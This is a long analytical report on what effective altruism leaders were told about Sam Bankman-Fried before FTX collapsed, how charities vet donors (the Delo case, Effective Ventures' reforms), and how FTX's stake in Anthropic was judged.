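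The evidence is most detailed for MacAskill. TIME reports that at least three people cautioned him in 2018 and 2019, citing four people and emails its reporter read. In one email, a senior figure wrote that they had raised concerns about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness with MacAskill, who had dismissed them as "rumor". The email is useful because its writer did not yet know about the fraud, though it gives only one person's view of how another reacted. A senior member of the movement who learned of the warnings later said that both Beckstead and MacAskill had significant evidence that Bankman-Fried was "not ethically good". The evidence is weakest for Karnofsky, because the article describes no specific conversation with him.

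Most of these sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their careers or wanted to stay out of the criminal case, but Bouscal gave her name. She recalled waiting in Stockholm airport in late 2018 while Tara Mac Aulay spoke to MacAskill by phone. Bouscal said MacAskill had taken Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened Tara". Bouscal is a close friend of Mac Aulay and once dated her, and she could have heard at most Mac Aulay's side of the call.

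MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an investigation that the centre's parent charity, Effective Ventures, had commissioned. Karnofsky did not respond to the questions TIME sent him. None of the three denied to TIME that there had been warnings.

Some people with a stake in the firm did not hear the news, or do not remember hearing it. Jaan Tallinn, who had lent money to Alameda and called in the loans, later told a reporter that he had never heard of any mismanagement there. His explanation, published by Semafor, was that Bankman-Fried seemed to have found other financing.

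Several leaders who heard the accusations saw them as an ordinary startup squabble or a case of "he said-she said", sources told TIME, and some distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics from her time running the centre. One early employee kept quiet because Bankman-Fried was close to MacAskill and could affect anyone's chances of working in the movement. Another, who did warn people, said Bankman-Fried had boasted that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over any accuser.

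### Leaving the centre's board

During the dispute, Bankman-Fried sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism's US arm. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reports, from a single source, that the centre's trustees considered allegations about his business ethics that year and took no action. TIME saw emails showing that leaders were debating his place on the board by the end of 2018. It also reports, based on one person whom investigators had contacted, that MacAskill helped conduct an internal investigation into the centre and Alameda in 2019. The two outlets may be describing the same inquiry under different dates.

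Tax records confirm that Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019. A spokesman for the centre declined to comment to Semafor, and the centre did not answer TIME's requests to explain the departure.

MacAskill gives a more routine explanation in his 2024 post. He recalls asking the investor most closely involved in the dispute, soon after it ended, whether Bankman-Fried should leave the board. The investor said there was no need. An employee of the centre later suggested that Bankman-Fried leave, because he added little to the board's diversity or skills and because the centre had hired former Alameda staff who were unhappy with him. In mid-2019 the centre began to reform its board, and Bankman-Fried agreed to go. The post does not mention any investigation, a notable omission if MacAskill helped to run one. By his own account, he had thought the dispute serious enough to ask whether Bankman-Fried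 was fit to serve on a charity's board.

### "You vouch for him?"

FTX then made Bankman-Fried a billionaire. MacAskill got back in touch in early 2021 to find out whether Bankman-Fried still planned to give his money away, and by January 2022 was helping to advise his foundation. On a podcast that year, MacAskill called himself "remarkably aligned with Sam".

In text messages to Elon Musk about Twitter, MacAskill offered an introduction to Bankman-Fried, whom he called "my collaborator". Musk asked, "You vouch for him?" MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well. TIME reprinted the messages, and their wording is not in dispute.

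In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill explains why he introduced Bankman-Fried to Musk. Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a good investment and thought a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger that cryptocurrencies run on, might help with moderating content. MacAskill had no strong opinion on either idea but wanted the two men to talk. He was in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half his wealth, which would have come to more than $100 billion. These reasons explain the introduction better than the endorsement. When Musk asked about Bankman-Fried, MacAskill praised his devotion to humanity's future. Someone with that devotion can still be dangerous to do business with, and former colleagues had been saying roughly that about Bankman-Fried since 2018.

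MacAskill had also helped to spread the story that Bankman-Fried, a billionaire, drove an old Corolla and lived with nine flatmates. They lived in a penthouse in the Bahamas that Lewis-Kraus values at $40 million. A senior member of the movement told Lewis-Kraus that the community had known about both the luxury and the frugality but talked only about the frugality, which was "something adjacent to a lie". MacAskill, who had visited the apartments, says the frugal picture was his honest impression. He had asked Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, why they lived in such luxury. Singh said that the company needed secure housing that would attract staff and that the island had little else to offer, which MacAskill found credible.

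### The Slack warning of July 2022

Senior figures in the movement shared a private Slack channel. Four months before the bankruptcy, a member wrote there that someone in government had mentioned investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime and then realising he was on the centre's board or helped "run EA or something". Bankman-Fried had left that board three years earlier. The member added that he was known in some circles for regularly breaking laws to make money, that some people closely associated his name with the movement's, and that there was a chance his reputation would get "much, much worse".

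Lewis-Kraus quotes the messages at length. One participant told him that they drew surprisingly little response, mostly thanks, and that it was hard to imagine the leaders had missed them. The day after the messages were posted, MacAskill suggested in the channel that Bankman-Fried moderate a discussion between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. MacAskill told Lewis-Kraus that he did not recall seeing the warnings and had "no clue" about any fraud.

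The rumour was second-hand and did not name a crime. Lewis-Kraus could not confirm that a federal investigation existed that July, and most people in the channel would have found it nearly impossible to check. The member who passed the rumour on presented it as a risk to the movement's image and assumed that people working on public relations were already handling it. That left nobody responsible for finding out whether it was true. Still, Beckstead ran Bankman-Fried's fund and MacAskill advised it, so either could have asked Bankman-Fried whether he was under investigation. Nothing published so far shows that anyone did.

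### Where MacAskill's account differs

In the days after the collapse, MacAskill tweeted about his rage at Bankman-Fried and his "self-hatred for falling for this deception", but did not mention the 2018 dispute. He then said little in public for well over a year, first on his lawyers' advice and later at the insistence of the law firm investigating for Effective Ventures. In April 2024 he published his forum post and gave two interviews, *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism* (Harris, 2024) and *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?* (Greenberg, 2024). His account conflicts with the magazine's on several points.

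| Point | TIME's sources | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| When the warnings came | In the weeks before the April 2018 confrontation and the months after it | He heard about the dispute only afterwards |
| What the complaints were | Lying, unethical conduct, a broken promise about ownership, refusal of standard business practices | Recklessness, no interest in management, poor handling of conflict, a wish to double down rather than accept a lower return |
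| Relationships with subordinates | People told him about them repeatedly | He heard in mid-2022 that Bankman-Fried had dated one person at early Alameda, and nothing bad about it |
| Whose side he took | Bankman-Fried's, according to Bouscal | Neither side's, though he was more in touch with those who left |
| The alleged threat | He "basically threatened" Mac Aulay | A heated conversation, as he recalls about something else, and the other person does not think he meant to intimidate |

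The conflict over dates may be smaller than it looks, because TIME gives a single period for the warnings to all three men and does not say that MacAskill was warned before the confrontation. His claim that the heated conversation was about something else is harder to judge. One commenter on his post found it very hard to believe. Another said that some of those who left Alameda had a record of misleading statements, but gave no examples.

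The most important difference between MacAskill's account and the magazine's is what the complaints were about. MacAskill lists criticisms of Bankman-Fried as a manager but does not say whether he also heard that Bankman-Fried was a liar. A reader of his post asked him about this. Several former Alameda people read a draft of his account and told him it was accurate, but he chose whom to ask, and his list could be accurate but incomplete. The magazine has more sources on this point, as well as emails from the time. MacAskill probably did hear complaints about honesty and took them as part of a messy quarrel in which he couldn't tell who was right.

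MacAskill is more convincing about what happened next. The people who left Alameda in 2018 had expected it to fail. When it and FTX made billions, many concluded that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured. During 2022 some of them advised the Future Fund, recommended grants for it or accepted its money. One later wrote that saying anything more negative by then would have meant ignoring how wrong the earlier predictions had been. MacAskill also recalls that the people he was still in touch with raised no concerns with him that year.

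A commenter called this evidence "completely meaningless" because people had a financial reason to stay on good terms with FTX. That objection is fair for people who took grants or paid roles. It is weaker for the former colleague who, MacAskill told Greenberg, kept most of his life savings on FTX, since he would have been very unlikely to do that if he expected Bankman-Fried to steal deposits.

### What there was to know

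By 2018, people who had worked with Bankman-Fried were calling him dishonest in business. They had also predicted that Alameda would collapse. The firm's later billions in profit disproved that prediction but had no bearing on whether he had misreported numbers to investors. Even so, MacAskill, and by his account many of the former colleagues, came to doubt the claim of dishonesty because the prediction had failed. *A personal reflection on SBF*, by an acquaintance who had known him since before Alameda, shows a related mistake. The acquaintance weighed the evidence for and against him instead of looking for an explanation that fitted both, and ended up unsure whether he was a force for good.

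Leaders could also see that Bankman-Fried might damage the reputation of anyone he funded, and they did not need proof of a crime to act on that risk. MacAskill told Greenberg that Bankman-Fried had wanted to call everything the FTX Foundation, but that he himself had pushed for a separate name, the Future Fund, because he thought it unwise to tie a foundation to a company, especially a crypto company. A commenter on the 2024 post recalled that some people had gone further and recommended against any closer affiliation with Bankman-Fried. The leaders' excuse is weakest here, because they saw the risk clearly enough to argue over the fund's name but then put two of the movement's best-known philosophers on its team.

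Prosecutors say the fraud that took customers' money began in 2019, after the people who gave the first warnings had left Alameda. None of TIME's early Alameda sources expected a crime on that scale, and those who warned the leaders say they did not report any specific criminal activity. Kerry Vaughan, who publicly accused the movement of laundering Bankman-Fried's reputation, wrote beneath the resignation letter from Beckstead and his colleagues that he was not claiming the leaders had known about fraud at FTX.

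However, a longtime member of the movement wrote in a comment on its forum, quoted by Lewis-Kraus, that they had heard about "pretty clearly illegal things" Bankman-Fried had done, and that they had emailed people to warn them about him. These were unconfirmed rumours heard in confidence, and the commenter did not say what he was rumoured to have done.

Even people who saw danger in FTX expected a different kind of failure. The commenter who recalled the advice against affiliation had put the risk of customers losing funds at 10 per cent a year in November 2021, and lowered it to 5 per cent the following March. This person was thinking of losses from hacking or bad investments. It seemed reassuring that FTX had survived a crash in crypto prices, attracted investment from Sequoia and passed an audit. The commenter still lost some savings in the bankruptcy. In March 2022, forecasters on the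 website Metaculus gave only a 1.3 per cent chance that FTX would default on any customer funds within the year.

In September 2022 MacAskill learned from Lewis, who was in the Bahamas researching his book, that Bankman-Fried had been raising money in the Middle East. MacAskill found this odd and asked Singh, a company insider, whether anything was wrong with the company. Singh, who later pleaded guilty, said no.

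### The comparison with professional investors

Kulveit's defence that professional investors also missed the fraud is a good one when it comes to the theft itself. Philosophers with no access to FTX's accounts had little chance of finding what the investors' analysts had missed, and even employees close to the inner circle kept large sums on the exchange.

Griffes had the stronger argument about Bankman-Fried's character. The movement's leaders knew Bankman-Fried personally, and MacAskill had also spoken to people who had worked for him and left. But MacAskill took the investments by Sequoia and the asset manager BlackRock as a sign that the early criticism was mistaken or out of date. That would be reasonable if those firms had looked into the events of 2018 and found nothing serious, but he does not say he knew whether they had. They may have invested without knowing about those events.

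Not all investors missed the signs. Alexander Pack, then at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly Capital, first met Bankman-Fried in November 2018, while in talks to become Alameda's first institutional backer. He and his team met Alameda's executives more than a dozen times over five or six months, and Fortune counts him among the few who saw problems and heeded them. He is only one case, and journalists looked for people like him after the collapse. But he started as an outsider, which suggests that a determined investor could learn something about how Bankman-Fried did business without knowing him for years.

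MacAskill no longer trusts venture capitalists to detect fraud, and he writes that doing so is often not in their interest. He thinks knowing how badly FTX was governed would have helped much more, since it had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. An adviser to the foundation could have asked about all three. The answers would not have exposed the theft, and Bankman-Fried might have lied, but he would have had difficulty explaining why a multibillion-dollar company could not name its chief financial officer. Another reader asked MacAskill whether he or anyone else at the foundation had raised the matter in late 2021.

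Lewis-Kraus concluded that the movement's leaders had behaved more or less normally, much as the venture capitalists did, and that their mistake was thinking they were exceptional. That is a fair judgement of their ability to spot fraud. But a venture fund spreads its money over many companies and expects some to fail. MacAskill and Beckstead had put their own names, and in effect the movement's, behind one man, so they had more reason than Sequoia to care whether he told the truth.

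## What checks did grant recipients make, and what checks do they make now?

A student with a Future Fund grant had no way to hear what MacAskill had heard about Alameda. Students and small charities could still run ordinary checks on a donor, and the 2020 charges against Ben Delo had given the movement a recent reason to do so. The Centre for Effective Altruism had responded to those charges by announcing stricter checks.

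### What a small nonprofit can check

Trustees, the board members legally responsible for a charity in England and Wales, have to know something about who funds it. The Charity Commission, their regulator, explains how in *Chapter 2* (2011) of its guidance on protecting charities from harm. For a large gift, trustees should identify the donor, verify their identity if the risk is high, learn what the donor's business does and get reasonable assurance about where the money came from. They have to do more when the risk is greater, but they aren't expected to identify people who put coins in a collecting tin.

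The Commission's warning signs include unusually large gifts, payments from a known donor through an unknown party, and money from places where financial regulation is weaker than in the UK. FTX's gifts were large, and the company operated from the Bahamas. Some payments may also have come through unfamiliar companies, since after the collapse Effective Ventures (EV), the pair of charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, needed time to work out which of its payers counted as FTX companies. A charity that received a foundation's grant from a trading firm's account would have had good reason to ask why. An honest answer would have revealed that Bankman-Fried kept his companies only loosely separate, though not that he was using customers' deposits.

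The Commission requires a charity only to make sensible checks and report what looks suspicious, not to work out whether a gift is illegal. Trustees who suspect that money came from crime should set it apart and tell the police, not return it to the donor. In one of the Commission's examples, an appeal for medical aid to Iraq accepted donations connected with improper deals under the UN's Oil-for-Food programme. The Commission faulted the trustees for asking too little about where the donations came from, even though they knew about the sanctions on Iraq. By that standard, how much a recipient should ask depends heavily on the risks it already knows about, and FTX was widely known to be a crypto company.

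British fundraisers also have a code of practice. The Fundraising Regulator's *Responsibilities of those who govern charitable institutions* requires a charity to carry out checks proportionate to the size and nature of a gift before accepting it.

American law has no close equivalent. Directors of a nonprofit owe it a duty of care, mostly under state law, and they must not deal with people under US sanctions. No general federal rule requires a charity to investigate the source of a gift that looks lawful. An American recipient of FTX money could therefore have done very little vetting without breaking any rule.

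| Check | How a small charity does it | What it could have found at FTX |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Look up the donor in company and charity registers and on sanctions lists | A real and famous donor, whose foundation had an unclear legal status |
| Source of funds | Ask which company is paying and how it earned the money; trace gifts of crypto | Perhaps payments from Alameda, but not the misuse of deposits |
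| Reputation | Search news and court records; call former colleagues | No criminal charges; accusations of dishonesty from people who left Alameda in 2018 |
| Repayment terms | Agree in writing when the money will arrive and when the charity may return it | Nothing about the fraud, but a clearer idea of which money was safe to spend |

Repayment terms matter because a charity can't always return a gift that has become embarrassing. The charity must use the money for its purposes, and trustees need a legal power to return it. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *New Charity Commission guidance on accepting, refusing and returning donations* (2024), advises charities to write that power into their donation contracts. Such a clause would not have protected anyone from the FTX estate's claims, which came from bankruptcy law and applied regardless of the grant agreement.

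### The Delo case

Delo's company, BitMEX, was an exchange for crypto derivatives, contracts whose value follows the price of a coin. In 2019 Delo signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by wealthy people to give away most of their money, and wrote that he wanted to safeguard future generations. That November, Open Philanthropy announced that he would help fund its grants. In *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Karnofsky (2019) expected Delo to contribute about $5 million a year at first. Open Philanthropy would choose the recipients, in fields that included risks from advanced AI, pandemic preparedness and effective altruism. Karnofsky explained the partnership by shared values and goals, and did not mention any checks on Delo or his company.

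Delo came into the movement through Effective Giving UK, a nonprofit that advises wealthy donors and later renamed itself Longview Philanthropy. It helped him choose the long-term future as his main cause and set up the partnership with Open Philanthropy. When Longview took $15 million from the Future Fund, it had already seen a crypto founder it advised run into legal trouble.

US authorities announced charges against Delo and his co-founders on 1 October 2020. The next day the Centre for Effective Altruism told the movement that it had learned of the charges from the news, as had Effective Giving UK and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership before receiving any of Delo's money. It had already told a few grantees that he was paying part of their grants, so its main funders, Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, paid the whole amount. Those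 grantees therefore lost no money, which may be one reason the case left so little impression. Two years later, the Future Fund had no second donor of that size to cover the grants it had promised.

Delo pleaded guilty to the charge over money-laundering controls on 24 February 2022, the same month the FTX Future Fund opened. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, said in *Founders Of Cryptocurrency Exchange Plead Guilty To Bank Secrecy Act Violations* that BitMEX filed no reports of suspicious activity between 2014 and September 2020. The company told the press and others that it had no American customers while it profited from thousands of them. Delo let one customer keep trading because he was "famous in Bitcoin", and falsified the record of where that customer lived.

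A judge sentenced Delo to 30 months of probation in June 2022, according to The Wall Street Journal's *BitMEX Co-Founder Sentenced to Probation on U.S. Compliance Charge* (2022). (Kahn gave the term as 30 days.) President Trump pardoned Delo and the other founders in March 2025, as a White House official confirmed in Reuters' *Trump pardons BitMEX co-founders, White House official says*. He also pardoned the company, two months after a federal judge had fined it $100 million, a penalty described in Bloomberg Law's *Trump Pardons BitMEX Crypto Exchange Co-Founder Arthur Hayes* (2025). Because the pardon lifted Delo's punishment but did not change what he did, a charity considering him as a donor today has to decide for itself whether the conduct he admitted still matters.

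### The checks of February 2021

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Operations update on donations* describes new checks that the centre announced four and a half months after the charges. An outside firm now researched everyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. Banks run the same kind of "know your client" check on new customers, and BitMEX had failed to run it on its customers. A second company, TRM, traced gifts of cryptocurrency. Transfers on most blockchains are public, so a tracing firm can follow coins back through earlier owners and flag any that passed through a known theft or a sanctioned account. The centre was also writing a policy with its lawyers to cover all donors. The new rules applied to every project inside the same legal entity, including 80,000 Hours and EA Funds, which makes grants.

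Some effective altruists thought the centre was being too strict. A board member of a charity that Delo had funded argued on the movement's forum that EA groups should almost never refuse money because of a donor's wrongdoing. If a few thousand dollars can save a life, he reasoned, then refusing that much must do at least as much good as saving a life, which he found hard to believe. He added that bad people should probably have less money, and that charities could protect their reputations by keeping such gifts anonymous. Another member replied that Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, had made a similar case for anonymous gifts after the scandal over Jeffrey Epstein's donations to MIT, and that the public reaction had been overwhelmingly hostile. The board member later wrote that a private conversation had persuaded him the centre was right, but that he couldn't disclose much of it.

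People who argue for taking the money consider the good a gift does but not what happens if the donor fails. A charity that relied on a gift to hire staff, or must repay money it has already spent, can end up worse off than if it had refused the gift. After FTX, this became the most expensive part of the problem, and commenters hardly mentioned it in the forum discussion of Delo.

Bankman-Fried's gifts were far above the $20,000 threshold, so the centre's rules required an outside check on him. It is not known whether anyone carried it out. Neither the centre nor EV has published what it did before accepting FTX money, and the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), which examined EV's UK charity, does not cover those checks. EV's later account of its reforms confirms that it had a donor policy before November 2022, but the chief executive of its US charity, who joined after the collapse,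 could not tell how much effort had gone into researching donors. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2024), a post by a pseudonymous critic, drew a long discussion in which the critic asked whether EV had followed its own rules, and no public answer has appeared.

If the centre ran the checks, they probably turned up no problems. An outside researcher in 2021 or early 2022 would have found a celebrated businessman with well-known investors and no charges against him. Coins from an exchange usually can't be traced back past it, because exchanges pool their customers' holdings in shared wallets, and coin tracing is no use for dollars sent from a bank account. One participant in the 2024 discussion wanted the centre held to its procedures but doubted that they would have raised any concerns about Bankman-Fried.

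The checks were also designed for a different scale of giving. Another effective altruist pointed out that the announcement did not make clear whether the checks grew with the size of the gift, and that a donor of tens of millions a year needs a tailored investigation. A routine search for court cases would miss the 2018 walkout at Alameda, but a few calls to former employees, some of whom the centre had hired, would reveal it.

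### Two organisations that said no

At least two organisations declined money the Future Fund offered them. One was Our World in Data, which received a $7.5 million offer in July 2022, according to Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*. A spokesperson said only that the organisation had been reviewing the offer, with due diligence checks, and decided not to go ahead.

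MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, received an offer of $485,000 in May 2022 for work on security against biological weapons. Like Our World in Data, it decided against finalising the gift, and it asked the fund to remove the grant from its website. Neither organisation would specify why.

The findings of the checks are therefore unknown. Our World in Data's trustees may have discovered something wrong at FTX, or they may equally have disliked the grant's conditions or thought that a publisher of public statistics should not depend on a crypto company. The timing is also uncertain because neither organisation gave the date of its decision. The trustees deserve credit for judgement under uncertainty if they decided in September, but if they were still reviewing the offer when CoinDesk published Alameda's balance sheet, the news alone gave them enough reason to refuse.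 The Topos Institute announced its refusal only after the bankruptcy, when refusing took no foresight.

At the least, Our World in Data's slow review protected it. It had an offer for months but didn't count on the money, so it had no gap in its budget and nothing to repay. A recipient that matched the Future Fund's 72-hour pace lacked that protection.

### Whose job was it?

People who defend the recipients usually start by arguing that a charity can learn only so much about a donor. EV's US chief executive doubted that even its present checks would have exposed FTX, and thought that a charity would have needed, at a minimum, financial experts to audit the company. One effective altruist remarked that plenty of charities had taken money from Enron and from Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme. On this view, a company's board, its investors and the authorities are responsible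 for catching fraud, and a donation from the founder does not make the charity responsible for it. The same writer made an exception for a donor who gives so much that he gains influence over the charity's programmes or membership, which fairly describes Bankman-Fried's place in the movement.

There was a case for extra caution even if nobody had detected the fraud. A charity can check crypto donors more closely without avoiding them altogether, and lawyers in England now commonly advise such checks. *Donations to charities thanks but no thanks*, by the law firm Birketts, describes a gift of cryptocurrency as a risk factor that calls for checks on the donor. Birketts published this advice after the FTX collapse, so it is poor evidence of what a charity should have known in 2022. The centre's own rules are better evidence, because it had singled out crypto gifts for tracing in February 2021,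 a year before the Future Fund existed.

Recipients could have spent only money that had arrived, or limited the share of their budget that came from any single new donor. Either measure would have reduced the harm without anyone having to guess that Bankman-Fried was stealing. Refusing all crypto money would have kept every recipient clear of FTX, but they would also have lost gifts from honest people in the industry, and the rule would not protect them from fraud by a donor in another business.

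Ozzie Gooen, an effective altruist who took part in the 2024 discussion, did not think any EA group outside FTX would have accepted responsibility for seriously investigating the company, which he estimated would have taken at least $60,000 of work. His impression was that Open Philanthropy did not see this as its job, and that the centre was in no position to investigate FTX while being paid by it. He doubted that EA groups had ever spent that much investigating Moskovitz either, and imagined that Moskovitz might complain if they did.

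Spending $60,000 made no sense for any one recipient, since many of the grants were smaller than that. Split across the 262 grants and investments that the Future Fund had made by June 2022, it would have come to only about $230 each. But the recipients had no shared body to commission the work, and the organisations large enough to act for everyone had the most to lose by offending the donor. Gooen thought that investigating someone as powerful as Bankman-Fried, and acting on the results, would have taken a great deal of financial independence.

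AnonymousEAForumAccount agreed that Open Philanthropy owed nobody an investigation, but judged the centre by the policy it had announced after the Delo case. The writer also rejected the comparison with Moskovitz, because several people had made credible complaints about Bankman-Fried while he sat on the centre's board. Both points seem right. Gooen's description of how responsibility was actually divided is convincing, but the centre had accepted at least part of that responsibility in writing.

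People who tried to raise concerns could see the gap. One member of the movement recalled going to the centre's community health team, which mostly handles interpersonal conflicts and misconduct, and finding it short of resources. Someone familiar with the team replied that judging whether a business was run responsibly was outside its core competence. Others thought Beckstead was the obvious person. He could have asked for more than any outsider could, but by then he also worked for Bankman-Fried.

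### What changed at Effective Ventures

EV has described its reforms in more detail than most organisations that took FTX money. It now checks the background of anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000 to EV or one of its projects. The 2021 threshold was lower, at $20,000 a year, but the new process is stricter in other ways. EV can check likely donors before they give, and staff are more willing to turn down money because of a person's character, even without evidence of a crime. EV also keeps a list of people whose money it will not take. The new process has led at least one project to decide against approaching a possible donor, though EV had not returned any gifts because of it when it described the changes.

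EV searches World-Check One, a commercial database of people with past legal trouble or reported misconduct. EV's US chief executive conceded that such tools can miss people the authorities haven't caught. World-Check One would have flagged Delo after October 2020, but very probably not before, and it would have shown nothing on Bankman-Fried until November 2022. Of the changes to donor checks, the attention to character is the most likely to have made a difference with FTX, provided the people judging Bankman-Fried were independent of him. In 2022, two of EV's trustees also worked for or advised his foundation.

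EV's financial changes may matter more than its donor checks. In 2022 some of its projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. The payments never came, so those projects had in effect spent general funds that EV had not assigned to any of them. EV now sets conditions on when projects can spend, requires them to hold enough money to survive a crisis, and has a plan for projects that run out. These rules work whether or not a failed donor was honest, so they don't depend on anyone's skill at spotting fraud.

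Before the collapse, EV was poorly staffed for this kind of work. In mid-2022 it housed about a dozen projects with combined budgets over $100 million and had one in-house lawyer, who started that July and covered the British side. Neither charity had a chief executive, so the boards made the main decisions. EV has since hired chief executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff, replaced every member of both boards, and required board members and chief executives to report conflicts of interest. It also made whistleblowing easier, which Cremer had asked for in early 2022.

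Some of these checks may not last, because EV is closing. Its boards decided to turn each project into an independent charity, partly so that a bad donor to one could no longer endanger the others. If 80,000 Hours now accepts money from a bad donor, the Centre for the Governance of AI, another former EV project, will not be held responsible. But each new charity has to write its own donor policy, and a small one will have fewer staff to apply it. EV's US chief executive advised them against copying the $50,000 threshold without considering their own circumstances.

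### Grantmakers, AI safety groups and new donors

Accounts as detailed as EV's are hard to find among grantmakers and AI safety groups. Regulators have not pushed British charities to refuse more gifts, either. *New guidance for charities facing decisions about donations* (Charity Commission, 2024) told trustees to start from a position of accepting donations and to weigh the risks of turning one down. EV chose to be more cautious than that. *New guidance on when trustees should accept, refuse, or return*, by the solicitor Furness, lists cases in which trustees must refuse, such as when the money comes from an illegal source or has illegal conditions attached, or when the donor lacked the mental capacity to decide. A lawful donor of doubtful character is not on that list, so trustees decide based on their view of the charity's interests.

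Vetting may have little practical use for the many AI safety groups that depend on one funder. A participant in the 2024 discussion considered what would happen if Moskovitz's fortune turned out to be fraudulent, which he thought extraordinarily unlikely. He argued that few organisations could survive a demand to repay four to six years of Open Philanthropy's grants, and that a few months' warning would hardly improve their chances. Another participant replied that the risk still matters for how fast a group should spend and whether more people should earn to give.

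The next large donors are likely to include people made rich by Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing. EV's rule is the same for every industry, so an Anthropic employee who sold shares and gave more than $50,000 to one of EV's remaining projects would go through the usual search and almost certainly pass. The source of the money would also be far easier to confirm than Bankman-Fried's was, because a listed company has to publish audited accounts and its shares have a public price.

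Such a gift might seem to compromise a charity's independence, a problem that a search for criminal records cannot detect. Under *Chapter 2*, trustees should think carefully about donations of this kind. A group that tests Anthropic's models, or campaigns over laws the company would have to obey, could have donors whose wealth rises and falls with the company's share price. EV's rules on reporting conflicts of interest cover board members and chief executives but not donors. A fall in the share price could also shrink many pledges at once. EV's rules on spending promised money would then help recipients, if the charities leaving EV have kept them.

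## How was the FTX investment in Anthropic judged, and why did the judgment change?

FTX invested more than twice as much in Anthropic as the Future Fund gave away in its whole existence, and received shares in return. When FTX failed, some effective altruists worried about who would own the shares. A year later, people hoped the shares would help repay FTX's customers. The estate sold them in 2024 for $1.34 billion, which looked like a good result until Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a price that would have made them worth about thirty times as much. By then, people mostly asked why the estate had sold so early, and few asked whether Anthropic should have taken FTX's money.

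### What FTX bought

Anthropic announced its $580 million Series B on 29 April 2022. Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024), a data sheet on the company's funding rounds, lists a closing date of 28 April and a price of $11.2261 a share. At that price, $500 million buys about 44.5 million shares, the same number the FTX estate later sold.

The data sheet lists the amount raised in the round as $981.5 million, far above the reported $580 million. The higher figure appears to be the share price multiplied by all 87.4 million Series B shares. At that price, $580 million would have bought only 51.7 million shares. Anthropic may have issued the rest for something other than new cash, such as the conversion of earlier loans, or it may have created more shares than it sold. Either way, the size of FTX's purchase is not in doubt.

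It is less clear who else from FTX invested. Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*, a condensed repost of a press interview with him in prison, reports that the announcement named Bankman-Fried and two of his colleagues. PYMNTS's *It's Not Just FTX*, written during his trial, reports that FTX's venture arm invested $500 million, Bankman-Fried another $80 million, and Caroline Ellison $10 million of her own. Those sums total $590 million, but the whole round was $580 million. Subtracting FTX's $500 million from the round leaves exactly $80 million, so someone may have credited Bankman-Fried with the other investors' money. Those investors' choice to join him drew little comment.

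Sources also disagree about when FTX invested. Head Topics dates the spending to late 2021, and *Anthropic envisage une liste de fonds souverains*, a French-language Reuters item by Rajesh, also gives 2021. The simplest explanation is that FTX paid or committed the money in late 2021 and Anthropic closed and announced the full round in April 2022. If so, Anthropic had to judge Bankman-Fried months before the announcement, when FTX was at its height.

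FTX first held 13.56 per cent of Anthropic, which implies that the company was worth about $3.7 billion. By early 2024 it held 7.84 per cent, according to the court filings Rajesh cites. FTX had not sold any shares, but Anthropic had issued new ones to later investors, so FTX's 44.5 million shares made up a smaller part of the company.

Anthropic had raised money only once before, about $125 million in its Series A of May 2021, so FTX supplied about 70 per cent of the money from its first two rounds. By comparison, people had expected Bankman-Fried to fund 40 per cent of longtermist grants in 2022.

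### Amodei's "red flags"

In a July interview for Big Technology's *the making of dario amodei* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Bankman-Fried was a good fit because he was optimistic about AI and interested in safety. But Amodei said he had also seen enough red flags to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares, which carry a stake in the company's value but no say in how it is run. He said Bankman-Fried's behaviour turned out to be "much, much, much more extreme and bad" than he had imagined.

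Reposts often quote Amodei as saying he saw "enough red flags", and people have treated the phrase as his own testimony about what he knew. The profile's wording is "sufficient red flags", which is the reporter's paraphrase. The profile quotes him directly only on how much worse things turned out. The "enough" version may come from the podcast of the full conversation, which the reporter planned to release the next day.

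If the account is accurate, Anthropic assessed Bankman-Fried's character and changed the terms of the deal because of what it found. Amodei did not say what the red flags were or who told him about them. He moved in the same effective altruist circles as Bankman-Fried, where former Alameda staff had been complaining since 2018, and he may have heard some of what MacAskill heard. Or he may just have found Bankman-Fried erratic, or been wary of anyone from crypto.

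If Amodei thought Bankman-Fried was reckless, it made sense to take his money but deny him a vote. But if Amodei had heard that Bankman-Fried lied to investors and kept poor records, he also had reason to ask whose money it was. Non-voting shares limited Bankman-Fried's influence over Anthropic but didn't protect FTX's customers, whose deposits he was spending. In his account, Amodei discusses only the investor's influence over the company.

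Amodei was also speaking more than two and a half years after the bankruptcy, when he had a strong reason to say he had been wary. The terms are better evidence than his memory of why Anthropic chose them, since a company's legal papers record what rights its shares carry. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI after long disputes over how its leaders ran it, and they had good reason to keep control away from any outsider buying more than a tenth of their new company. If Anthropic offered the same terms to other large investors, the terms are weak evidence of what it thought of Bankman-Fried.

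Bankman-Fried told an interviewer that he had spoken with Amodei soon after Amodei left OpenAI and found him intelligent, dedicated and knowledgeable. He said he chose Anthropic because it seemed far more committed to developing AI responsibly than the other major companies.

### From a worry to a hope

In November 2022, some effective altruists asked what a buyer of FTX's Anthropic shares would get, and whether that included a board seat. Many of them saw Anthropic as a company that put safety first, which a court seeking the highest bid would have no reason to consider. One person correctly guessed that the shares might carry no voting rights. Someone also guessed that the estate would find it very hard to recover anything close to what FTX had paid.

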